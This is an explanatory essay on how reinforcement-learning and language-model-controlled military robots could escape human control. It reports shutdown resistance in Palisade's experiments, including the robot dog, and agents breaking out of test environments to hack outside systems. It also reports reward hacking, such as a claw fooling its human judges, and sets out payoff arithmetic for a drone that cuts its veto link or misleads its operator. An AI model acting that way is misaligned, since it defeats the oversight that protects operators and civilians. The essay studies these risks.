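Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score. A scouting drone, for example, might be trained to find a vehicle in a valley. At each moment it receives an observation, such as a camera image and its own speed and height, and takes an action, such as turning left or climbing. The training software then adds a number, called the reward, to the drone's score, perhaps +10 for finding the vehicle, -1 for each minute in the air and -100 for a crash. The drone's policy, which turns observations into actions, is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable values. The first flights are close to random. After each batch of flights, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high scores become more likely.

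The algorithm optimises the total reward over the whole flight, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight. If each step reduces the value of a reward by 1 per cent, a reward of 10 that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 3.7. A trained drone may still spend a minute climbing, which brings no reward at first, because the view from above leads to a reward later.

Trial and error can discover things that no person would have tried. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising cases from AI research, retells how the program AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that broke Go's conventions and helped it win. Armies want this inventiveness, but trial and error can also find flaws in how a robot's performance is scored.

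*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) describes training simulated aircraft with a reward of +1,000 for a victory and -1,000 for a defeat. Those results come too rarely for an untrained policy to learn from, so an aircraft also earns smaller rewards for pointing its nose at the enemy and loses points when a missile threatens it. The reward in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) is the sum of four terms, which cover progress toward the destination, exposure to threats, leaving the assigned airspace and staying under attack for too long. None of the four concerns bystanders. That makes sense in a simulation without airliners, but a policy trained there doesn't learn to avoid them.

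A robot normally receives rewards only during training. Once engineers freeze the policy and install it, the robot collects no more points and repeats the behavior that earned high scores. The phrase "seeks points" is shorthand for this behavior.

### Rewards that leave something out

Designers can reward only what they can measure, and they tend to leave out whatever they take for granted. In 2016 researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Boats can raise their score by hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. It didn't finish the race, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

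In the war game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded simulated units for damaging an enemy's health or shields, but some enemies had shields that recharged. The units learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for their shields to recharge and damage them again. A real robot with this reward would get the most reward by prolonging a fight it could have ended.

A robot can learn the wrong goal even when people judge its behavior. In a 2017 experiment, people watched video of a robotic claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to fool them by stopping in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The researchers had to notice the problem before they could fix it, which they did by adding visual cues for depth.

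Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe a hypothetical military version. An army wants less enemy activity in a city, so it rewards a weapon for reducing the gunfire its sensors detect. The weapon begins attacking every source of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks. As in the boat race, the machine finds a way to improve the measurement that is easier than achieving the intended aim.

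Designers can rule out some of these errors mathematically. Suppose a drone earns one point for each kilometre it moves toward its destination and loses one for each kilometre it moves away. Flying in a circle then earns nothing, because the gains and losses cancel. In CoastRunners, by contrast, each lap earned more points because the targets came back. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites the general result, which Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. If φ(s) measures how promising a situation s is, and γ is the discount on later rewards, then a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from s to s′ never changes which policy is best. This guarantee covers only the bonus, so if the main reward leaves out harm to civilians, the best policy will still take no account of it.

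A small change to a reward can also reverse the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, puts an agent in a small world with pits. If the reward for falling into a pit exceeds 7.774, the best policy is to head for the nearest one. With the reward set at +20, the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. An agent can also end up in pits because it has learned poorly, even though the reward makes avoiding them the best policy, and the two agents' behaviour looks the same. The exercise's designers at first mistook a case of poor learning for a case of bad reward. Investigators of a wrongful shooting by a trained robot would face the same difficulty. The distinction would matter because more training corrects poor learning but makes a robot better at pursuing a bad reward.

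### The right reward and the wrong goal

A robot can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains this with an earlier experiment in which an agent earned a reward only if it collected a coin in a video game. The coin was normally at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different aim from the one intended in training.

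Suppose an army trains robots to guard a bridge, rewarding them for stopping enemy vehicles and penalising them heavily for attacking anything else. In every exercise, the enemy comes from the east and friendly traffic from the west. A policy of stopping whatever comes from the east then earns exactly the same score as a policy of stopping enemy vehicles, so the training favours neither. If refugees flee from the east in a real war, robots that learned the first policy would attack their buses as skilfully as they attacked enemy vehicles in training.

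*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how often unusual cases must appear in training, a question similar to how many exercises would need to include refugees. In one task, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. Under standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mix, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese lay elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the mazes. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in about 1 per cent of mazes were enough to stop the mouse heading for the dish.

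If the cheese is away from the corner in only one maze in 100, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the possible score. Training never finds the perfect policy, and an algorithm that stops at 99 per cent of the maximum can produce this one. Engineers who looked at the average score would conclude that the mouse was nearly perfect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy based on regret, the gap between the score a policy gets in a situation and the best score possible there. A second program searches for situations with high regret and gives the learner more of them. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores badly when the cheese is far from the corner, so the program soon gives it many such mazes. Every version of this method taught the right goal when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1 per cent of the original mazes. The methods still failed when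 such mazes were too rare for the program to find, and one version did worse than standard training on a harder task because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong. In the bridge case, such a program would help only if the simulator could produce refugees and somebody had made sure that attacking them lowered the score.

Retraining may not remove a wrong goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them to find a different one. They gave 108 agents a choice between two objects in 276 combinations, some with colours and shapes the agents had never met. Although nothing in the training governed these choices, each agent behaved as if it had a fairly stable ranking of objects. The ranking predicted which object the agent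 chose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs that the researchers had not used to estimate it. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features that had nothing to do with the new goal. If combat robots learn in a similar way, an army that retrained its bridge robots to guard a depot could not assume that the old habit had gone. These were small agents in simple mazes, though, and nobody has published the same test on a weapon.

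### Conditions unlike those in training

A robot in unfamiliar surroundings may also lose its skill. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Eckersley (2018) warned militaries that rare weather, changes in people's behaviour or deliberate deception by an enemy could make systems trained by reinforcement learning misbehave, perhaps catastrophically. War also changes the conditions a robot was trained for. Colijn and Podar give the example of armies that change their uniforms during a long conflict. A robot trained on last year's uniforms could mistake its own side's new ones for the enemy's.

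Training in simulation can also cause failures, because learners exploit errors in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. This worked only because the imitation was inaccurate, so it would have failed in the real game. A drone that learned to dodge missiles by exploiting a similar error would perform well in simulation but fail against real missiles.

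Current research on air combat has yet to move from simulation to real aircraft. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) summarises a doctoral thesis in which simulated fighters that trained together for a team reward developed tactics that real pilots recognised. Other models in the thesis learned a demanding manoeuvre from 30 expert flights. Adding artificially generated examples improved their performance in some conditions and worsened it in others. The research had not yet included fights in three dimensions, checks against real flight data or tests with aircraft hardware.

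### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. Hamilton said the drone got points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes refused permission. He said that when its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send refusals.

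The story spread around the world, but it was not true. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the simulation took place, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The story is therefore an argument, not evidence from a test. Hamilton still maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

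Suppose a drone is trained to earn points on a mission with ten targets worth 10 points each, and its operator vetoes four of them. If the drone obeys, it destroys six targets and earns 60 points, but if it cuts the radio link that carries the vetoes, it destroys all ten and earns 100. If the trainers deduct a penalty P for cutting the link, the drone earns 100 − P for doing so, and obeying scores higher only if P is greater than 40.

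A penalty of 50 points would therefore work on this mission. But if the operator vetoed six targets, obeying would earn 40 points and cutting the link would earn 50. Even on this mission, the penalty would fail if the training software noticed only 70 per cent of cut links. The average penalty would then be 35 points, so cutting the link would earn an average of 65 points, compared with 60 for obeying.

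Even a huge penalty for cutting the link would not apply to other ways of avoiding a veto, such as flying behind a hill where the radio doesn't work. The trainers might then award points only for targets that the operator had approved, so that the drone would gain nothing from the operator's silence. But that reward would favour a drone that got the operator to approve all ten targets, for example by sending pictures from angles that made a school look like a missile site. The claw that fooled its human judges learned a similar trick.

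| What the drone does | Points for every target destroyed | Same, with a penalty of 50 for cutting the link | Points only for approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys four vetoes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cuts the link | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Flies out of radio contact | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Misleads the operator into approving all ten | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible, for instance with a geofence (a boundary that the software will not let the weapon cross). This is a good objection, because a hard block is separate from the learned policy and no number of points can outweigh it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* explores a related remedy, in which a learner maximises its reward while keeping something else within a fixed limit.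 In that gridworld, however, the designers had created the loophole themselves and knew exactly what to limit. A geofence around the operator would not protect the communication tower unless the weapon's designers had foreseen that the tower might be attacked too.

Another weakness in the story is that a drone trained by trial and error in a simulator can learn only behaviour that the simulator allows. It could learn to kill the operator only if the engineers had modelled the operator as something the drone could attack, and had made the vetoes stop when the operator died. They would probably notice this behaviour before installing the trained software on a real aircraft.

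Something faintly similar happened in early experiments with the video game StarCraft II. According to Dharna and colleagues, units raised their reward by leaving the area where the learning software controlled them, because the game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle well. Through trial and error, the software had learned to raise the score by changing what controlled the units, and the researchers realised this only when they looked at what the units were doing. No human was giving orders, so the units were not disobeying anyone.

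### Why almost any goal could favour staying switched on

The drone in the story evades control to destroy missile sites. Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any other goal could lead to similar behavior. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies.

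*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing people from unplugging it serves the goal. If someone keeps trying, killing that person also serves the goal, because nothing in the goal counts against murder. More computing power and money would help the robot win, which gives it a reason to break into computers or rob banks. It would even resist an update that taught it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

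A robot can gain by avoiding shutdown even if nobody has given it a fear of death. If it expects to earn V more points by staying on, and some action loses it c points but lowers its chance of shutdown by p, the action raises its expected score whenever p × V is greater than c. For example, a patrol robot that expects 100 more points would gain from a detour that loses it 3 points but cuts its chance of shutdown by ten percentage points.

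*The Veto Variable* (2026) links goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal its makers did not intend, to the incentive to escape human override. A human's power to override a system is an obstacle to nearly any goal, so the system has this incentive whatever goal it learned, even if the intended one was harmless. Defense One's *Could smarter robots turn against their masters?* reports Omohundro's worry that arms races would push militaries to develop such systems faster. He recommended developing them in careful stages.

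It is less clear how far the argument applies to real robots. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the original reasoning compelling but mainly philosophical, so they tried to put it in mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The argument concerns systems that work out the consequences of their actions. A policy that has learned only to steer toward missile sites does not calculate the effect of an off switch that was not part of its training. Researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown, but those models can reason about the switch in words. Engineers can also keep interruptions from shaping what a robot learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning methods, under certain conditions, find the same best policy as if nobody had interrupted them.

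Armies build many of their robots to be expendable. An attack drone succeeds by blowing itself up, so it has no use for a long life or a stockpile of batteries. This is a good reason to doubt that such drones would hoard resources or fight for their own survival, but a weaker reason to expect them to accept a recall. A drone that scores 100 points for exploding on its target and none for returning home would score higher by ignoring a recall and hitting the target, even though doing so would destroy it.

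Other military robots are too expensive to throw away, and their designers may train them to survive. The simulated fighters in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lose 5 points for crashing or being shot down and only 0.1 for each shot they fire. Training with these penalties teaches a fighter to avoid enemy fire, which is what an air force wants. The fighter would learn to avoid an off switch only if training also led it to associate the switch with losing points.

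### Robots that gain by deferring

A different kind of goal could give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

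Suppose a robot at a checkpoint must decide whether to fire on a truck. Firing earns it 10 points if the truck carries attackers (probability 0.6) and loses it 20 if the truck carries a family (probability 0.4). Firing at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a human who knows what is in the truck, the human will allow an attack on the attackers and stop an attack on the family, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains by waiting because the human knows something it doesn't, and a veto saves it from losing 20 points, whereas in Colonel Hamilton's story a veto lost the drone 10 points.

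The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes more confident. If it put the probability of attackers at 0.9, firing at once would be worth 7 and waiting would be worth 9. A robot that was completely certain would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose by it if the human sometimes made mistakes. If the human chose wrongly a quarter of the time, waiting would be worth 6.25 to the robot that is 90 per cent sure, less than the 7 it would get by firing at once. The robot that is 60 per cent sure would still defer, because waiting would be worth 2.5 and its best alternative would be worth 0.

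*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much uncertainty consults the human so readily that it becomes useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available to the robot. They also noted that the human is the only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information itself and then decide.

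As with any other handover to a person, jamming or lack of time can prevent a robot from deferring. Tired operators also make mistakes, and a confident robot gains by ignoring fallible people. Engineers would also have to make the robot uncertain about what its targets are worth. A drone trained with a fixed number of points for each missile site has no such uncertainty, so an operator's refusal gives it no reason to revise its plan.

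### Behaviour that nobody fully understands

Commanders may have to work with robots they cannot predict long before engineers can build one that reliably defers. In *How to Train Your AI Soldier Robots* (2020), Thomas Hamilton, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expected robots that learn from huge numbers of simulated battles to develop behaviour so complex that soldiers would describe it as personality. He doubted that anyone would fully understand such a personality or predict everything the robot would do. Behaviour that worked well in one situation might be dangerous in another, and he saw no reason to rule out "artificial mental illness".

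He was not arguing against such robots, and pointed out that an army could copy what one experienced robot had learned into any number of others, which no army can do with soldiers. But identical robots might make a poor team, so he suggested keeping a library of different personalities and choosing a mix for each mission. This would also limit the damage from a wrong goal, because a flaw in one policy would not be in every robot. He wanted units to train continuously on test ranges so that human commanders could learn what to expect.

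The essay is a forecast and reports no experiments. Brown and Young's maze results partly support it, since their agents had leftover preferences that nobody had asked for. The results also offer some hope, because a simple mathematical model predicted with good accuracy what an agent would prefer in new mazes from its training history. If something similar worked for combat robots, engineers could look for dangerous habits before a robot met the situation that revealed them. This is a distant prospect, because combat is far more complicated than a maze with two objects.

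### Which armed systems learn

In weapons now in service, machine learning is mostly used for vision. Developers trained the vision systems of Ukraine's target-locking drones on images, and apparently did the same for the Zaporizhzhia drone. This training usually teaches a system to match images to labels and does not reward it for winning a battle. Such a system can mistake a bus for a tank, but it does not plan ways to get around its operator.

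Machine-learning systems that choose manoeuvres and tactics have reached the testing stage. In 2023 the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency let such systems fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots aboard. There is no public evidence that any military has put into service a weapon trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to attack, although secrecy makes this hard to rule out.

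There is also no public evidence of an armed system that keeps learning on its own after deployment. Armies have a strong reason to avoid this, because a weapon that changed its own behaviour would no longer be the one they had tested, and under the US directive testers would have to evaluate it again. Developers can instead collect recordings from the field, retrain the software and send out an update. This lets people check each version, but a newly learned mistake can also reach a whole fleet in one day.

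### How plausible the route is

Reward errors and goal misgeneralisation are easy to reproduce, and researchers have shown them repeatedly in games and small simulated worlds, sometimes by accident. The claim that they could lead a robot to kill people its commanders did not mean to attack is still an inference, because the weapons in service do not appear to use learned tactics. If armies do field weapons with learned tactics, individual incidents are likely sooner or later. They may be hard to recognise, since a robot that shoots the wrong people because of a misgeneralised goal looks much like one that mistook them for someone else.

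Robots could sustain a campaign against humans if many of them shared the same learned policy and their owners kept launching them, perhaps because the wrong goal produced good results most of the time. The owners could end the campaign by grounding the fleet, unless the robots had also learned to avoid recall, a behavior nobody has shown in a military robot.

The kinds of learned policy that researchers are now testing for combat are very unlikely to cause a lasting loss of human control in this way. The robots would have to understand what an off switch does, plan ways around it, and find their own fuel and ammunition, without having practised any of this. A policy that has learned only to fly and fight has little ability to do so, though general-purpose AI models have much more.

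## Robots directed by general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model gives a robot abilities that written rules and learned combat policies do not. The model can read signs, follow orders in ordinary language, write computer code and guess what a person on camera is about to do. A robot would need abilities like these to get around an off switch that nobody had trained it to notice. In a small experiment, a robot dog controlled by a language model sometimes interfered with its own shutdown. Researchers disagree about what this behaviour means. There is no public evidence that any army lets a general-purpose model decide when to fire a weapon.

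### From an order to a movement

A language model takes in text and produces text, and a multimodal model also accepts images. Engineers can use one to control a robot by connecting it to a camera and to software that drives the motors. Suppose a soldier tells a ground robot to check the far side of a bridge. The model receives the order and a camera image, then writes a plan, perhaps to go around a crater and cross on the left. It sends the first step as a short command or piece of code to a separate controller, which moves the wheels or legs. The next image shows the result, so the model can correct the plan before it sends another step. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) applied an unmodified software-engineering agent to robot manipulation, where it used the same process of trial and correction that it uses to debug code.

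The separate controller is there because large models are slow. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, according to *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The models tested produced one every two and a half to five seconds. A robot walking at a metre a second would cover up to five metres between decisions. Even when the researchers paused the simulation to give the models time to respond, no model got a humanoid up from the floor. The models did much better at steering a four-legged robot when they only had to send a speed and direction to a controller that handled the walking. Berman and colleagues concluded that testing a model by itself will understate what it can do inside a complete robot.

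Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A general-purpose model can supervise this controller by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposes. On familiar kitchen tasks, the controller performed worse with every supervisor Berman and colleagues tested than it did alone, partly because some supervisors overrode good movements. On three new tasks that the controller could not do alone, the stronger supervisors sometimes succeeded.

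For a model directing a robot, feedback matters as much as planning. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese article on a simulated contest between leading models, reports that when researchers stopped telling a model how far its last movement had missed, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent and its average task time rose from 32 to 58 minutes. Without a record of its earlier actions, a model that had picked up a block kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

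### What the best models can do in late 2026

General-purpose models have become much better at controlling robots in the past few months. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave leading models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep any notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task in rooms it had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

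Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But no model put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they got only five dishes into the dishwasher. So walking to a place and looking around, which is most of what a scout does, is already among the easier tasks, at least in simulation.

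Progress on real machines is slower. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that compares robot-control systems, ranks two language models above every system built specially for robots. But on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully finished only one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the best system would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, and about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The higher figure deserves little confidence because it projects a full year from only three months of progress.

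Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on 10 November. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines picked metal brackets from bins and put them in the right containers with a 96 per cent success rate. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The company did not disclose how many trials it ran, and a production line is far more orderly than a battlefield.

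General-purpose AI models still make mistakes when steering robots through ordinary surroundings. Berman and colleagues had several models steer a real robot dog toward a table marked with a large blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin in the robot's path but classified it as safely off to one side, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. None of the models completed one loop of an office corridor. Newer models have since appeared, but an armed robot that confused a reflection with its target could kill someone even if the model steering it had no hostile aim.

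### New ways to go wrong

An open-ended order leaves the robot to decide what its commander meant. If an officer tells robots to "clear the bridge", he may want them to remove debris, move civilians to safety or attack the soldiers holding it. A robot programmed with a fixed list of commands would probably reject the order because it isn't on the list. A general-purpose model will usually choose an interpretation and act on it, and most of the time this is what makes it useful.

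*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) explains why robots that plan their own actions are hard to make safe. Engineers used to map an industrial arm's path and put a cage around the arm, but they cannot do this for a robot that invents its plan on the spot. They also cannot judge whether a movement is safe without knowing its context. The same tilt of a kettle is harmless over a mug but can badly burn a child's hand. A failure of judgment that might make a chatbot say something false may make a robot do irreversible damage.

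A general-purpose model can also predict what people are about to do. Unlike the learned combat policies now in testing, a multimodal model has learned from its training text what a button labelled "shutdown" is for. It can infer that a soldier walking toward the button may be about to end the model's task, even if no robot it controls has ever encountered such a button.

The model may also have aims it learned in earlier training. An AI company might reward a model for finishing long programming jobs despite obstacles, and an arms maker might later connect that model to a patrol robot. If the model learned to finish whatever it starts, the robot could behave the same way, even though the arms maker never rewarded it for doing so. This habit would give the model a reason to stay switched on, as Omohundro argued almost any goal would, and this time the system could plan how to do so.

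### Military trials

The clearest military use of these models so far is turning speech into instructions for drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for "orchestrator" software that would let a commander direct a swarm by voice. Defense Magazine's *SpaceX Enters the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Race for Voice-Controlled Drone Swarms* gives the example order "Secure the eastern perimeter with reconnaissance drones." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that two competitors were working with OpenAI. People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would translate commands but not operate the swarm, choose targets or connect to weapons.

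Elon Musk's SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI entered the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone technology, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. In November the Pentagon said it had advanced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a programme whose own contest for companies had also begun in January. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes software that lets one person direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The announcement emphasises the operator's control and does not mention language models, so their part in the software is unclear.

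Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a combat-support vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The unveiling gives little indication of whether soldiers use the vehicle or how much the model controls.

Defence officials quoted by The Decoder were uneasy about putting generative AI in weapons and wanted to limit it to translating commands. This would reduce the risk, since a translator cannot fire anything by itself. But translating ordinary language requires interpretation. When an officer says "secure the perimeter", the software has to determine how far the perimeter extends and whether the drones may attack someone who crosses it. Showing the officer this interpretation and waiting for approval would catch many mistakes if the officer had time to read it.

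Command software may matter more than the models inside individual robots. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that defence contractors already sell systems that assign tasks to drones and propose attacks, and have formed partnerships with companies that make leading models. They cite simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some of the twelve models tested deceived people or disobeyed a supervisor by launching nuclear strikes. The models were playing roles in written scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real command post. But it does suggest that giving a model a written order not to fire is a poor substitute for locking the weapon.

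### The robot dog and the red button

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the robot off at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model interfered with the software that handled the shutdown after seeing a person press the button. When the researchers told the model to allow shutdown, it still interfered in some simulated trials, but less often.

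Ten trials with the physical robot are too few to estimate the rate precisely. With three cases in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated trials give a much narrower interval of roughly 42 to 62 per cent. The two results are compatible, because if the physical robot's true rate were 52 per cent, ten trials would still produce three or fewer cases about 14 per cent of the time.

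The physical trials show that the behaviour can happen outside a simulation. But the robot dog was unarmed, and the experimenters had given the model access to the code that handled its own shutdown. Careful engineers would keep that code where the model could not change it, or have the shutdown button cut the power directly.

### Survival or confusing orders

The dog experiment followed a dispute over an earlier test on computers. Palisade had asked models to work through a series of maths problems, then warned them partway that requesting the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models produce their behaviour, ran a similar test and offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*.

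The team suspected that the models had received two conflicting instructions with no indication of which took priority. With the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight on to the shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers warned it that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over everything else, the figure rose to 100 per cent, and it stayed there even when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The same clear instructions eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models, each tested over 500 runs.

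The 7 per cent figure covers only immediate shutdowns. The team counted every other run as a failure, even if the model just took a quick look at the files or tried to save its answers, so the other 93 per cent were not all sabotage. In a third of its failures with the original instructions, the model wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

DeepMind's researchers concluded that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive and better evidence that unclear instructions can cause accidents. They did not say that their wording would always work, and 1,000 runs without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. If an army sent a stop order to 10,000 robots with that failure rate, about 30 would not stop.

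A reader of the team's report objected that the distinction matters less than it seems. A model that avoids shutdown so it can finish its maths problems has reasoned as Omohundro feared, without valuing its own survival. Clear instructions may stop it from acting on that reasoning in this case, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that following an instruction to finish one task is much narrower than a general tendency to stay on. The researcher is right that the test does not show a lasting drive, but the reader seems right about the danger, because people in front of an armed robot are no safer if it ignores its off switch to finish a patrol than if it does so to preserve itself.

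Unclear instructions do not seem to fully explain why some models resist shutdown. In Palisade's peer-reviewed study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. The models differed greatly, and small changes in wording had large effects. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives before a user's request. An army would probably put its permanent safety rules in the system prompt.

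DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than the ones it had written. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what counts as a clear instruction. Soldiers giving orders under fire are unlikely to word them as carefully as either group did.

Two changes to the robot-dog experiment would help distinguish the explanations. First, researchers could tell the model, in several different wordings, that the button takes priority over the patrol. If the model interferes because it is confused, it should stop under any wording that a person would find clear. If it continues, it is putting the patrol above its orders. Second, researchers could press the button after the patrol has ended. Interference at that point would suggest a preference for staying on, because the model would no longer have a patrol to finish.

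When DeepMind's team made the second change in the maths test, all three models complied every time. This is good evidence that those models had no strong preference for staying on. Newer models might differ, especially if companies train them on longer tasks. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which models resisted the deletion of another model. Having a task of their own interrupted may not explain that resistance.

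Any such test has to be realistic enough that the model does not treat it as a game. A physical robot helps, because a model is less likely to treat a room with a real person in it as a puzzle. Testers would also need hundreds of trials, since a drop in the rate from 30 to 15 per cent could easily go unnoticed in ten trials.

### Failures outside robots

The most serious misbehaviour by AI systems in 2026 involved computer networks. OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. The agents had no bodies or weapons, but they crossed a boundary their developers had meant to hold, and outsiders bore the consequences. An agent might cross such a boundary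 simply because something outside it helps with its task, so the break-ins do not establish that the agents were trying to escape human control.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it has since removed live internet access from its leading training runs and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast for a data centre, but a robot that attacked once every ten seconds would make three more attacks in that time. A robot whose communications were jammed would not receive the order.

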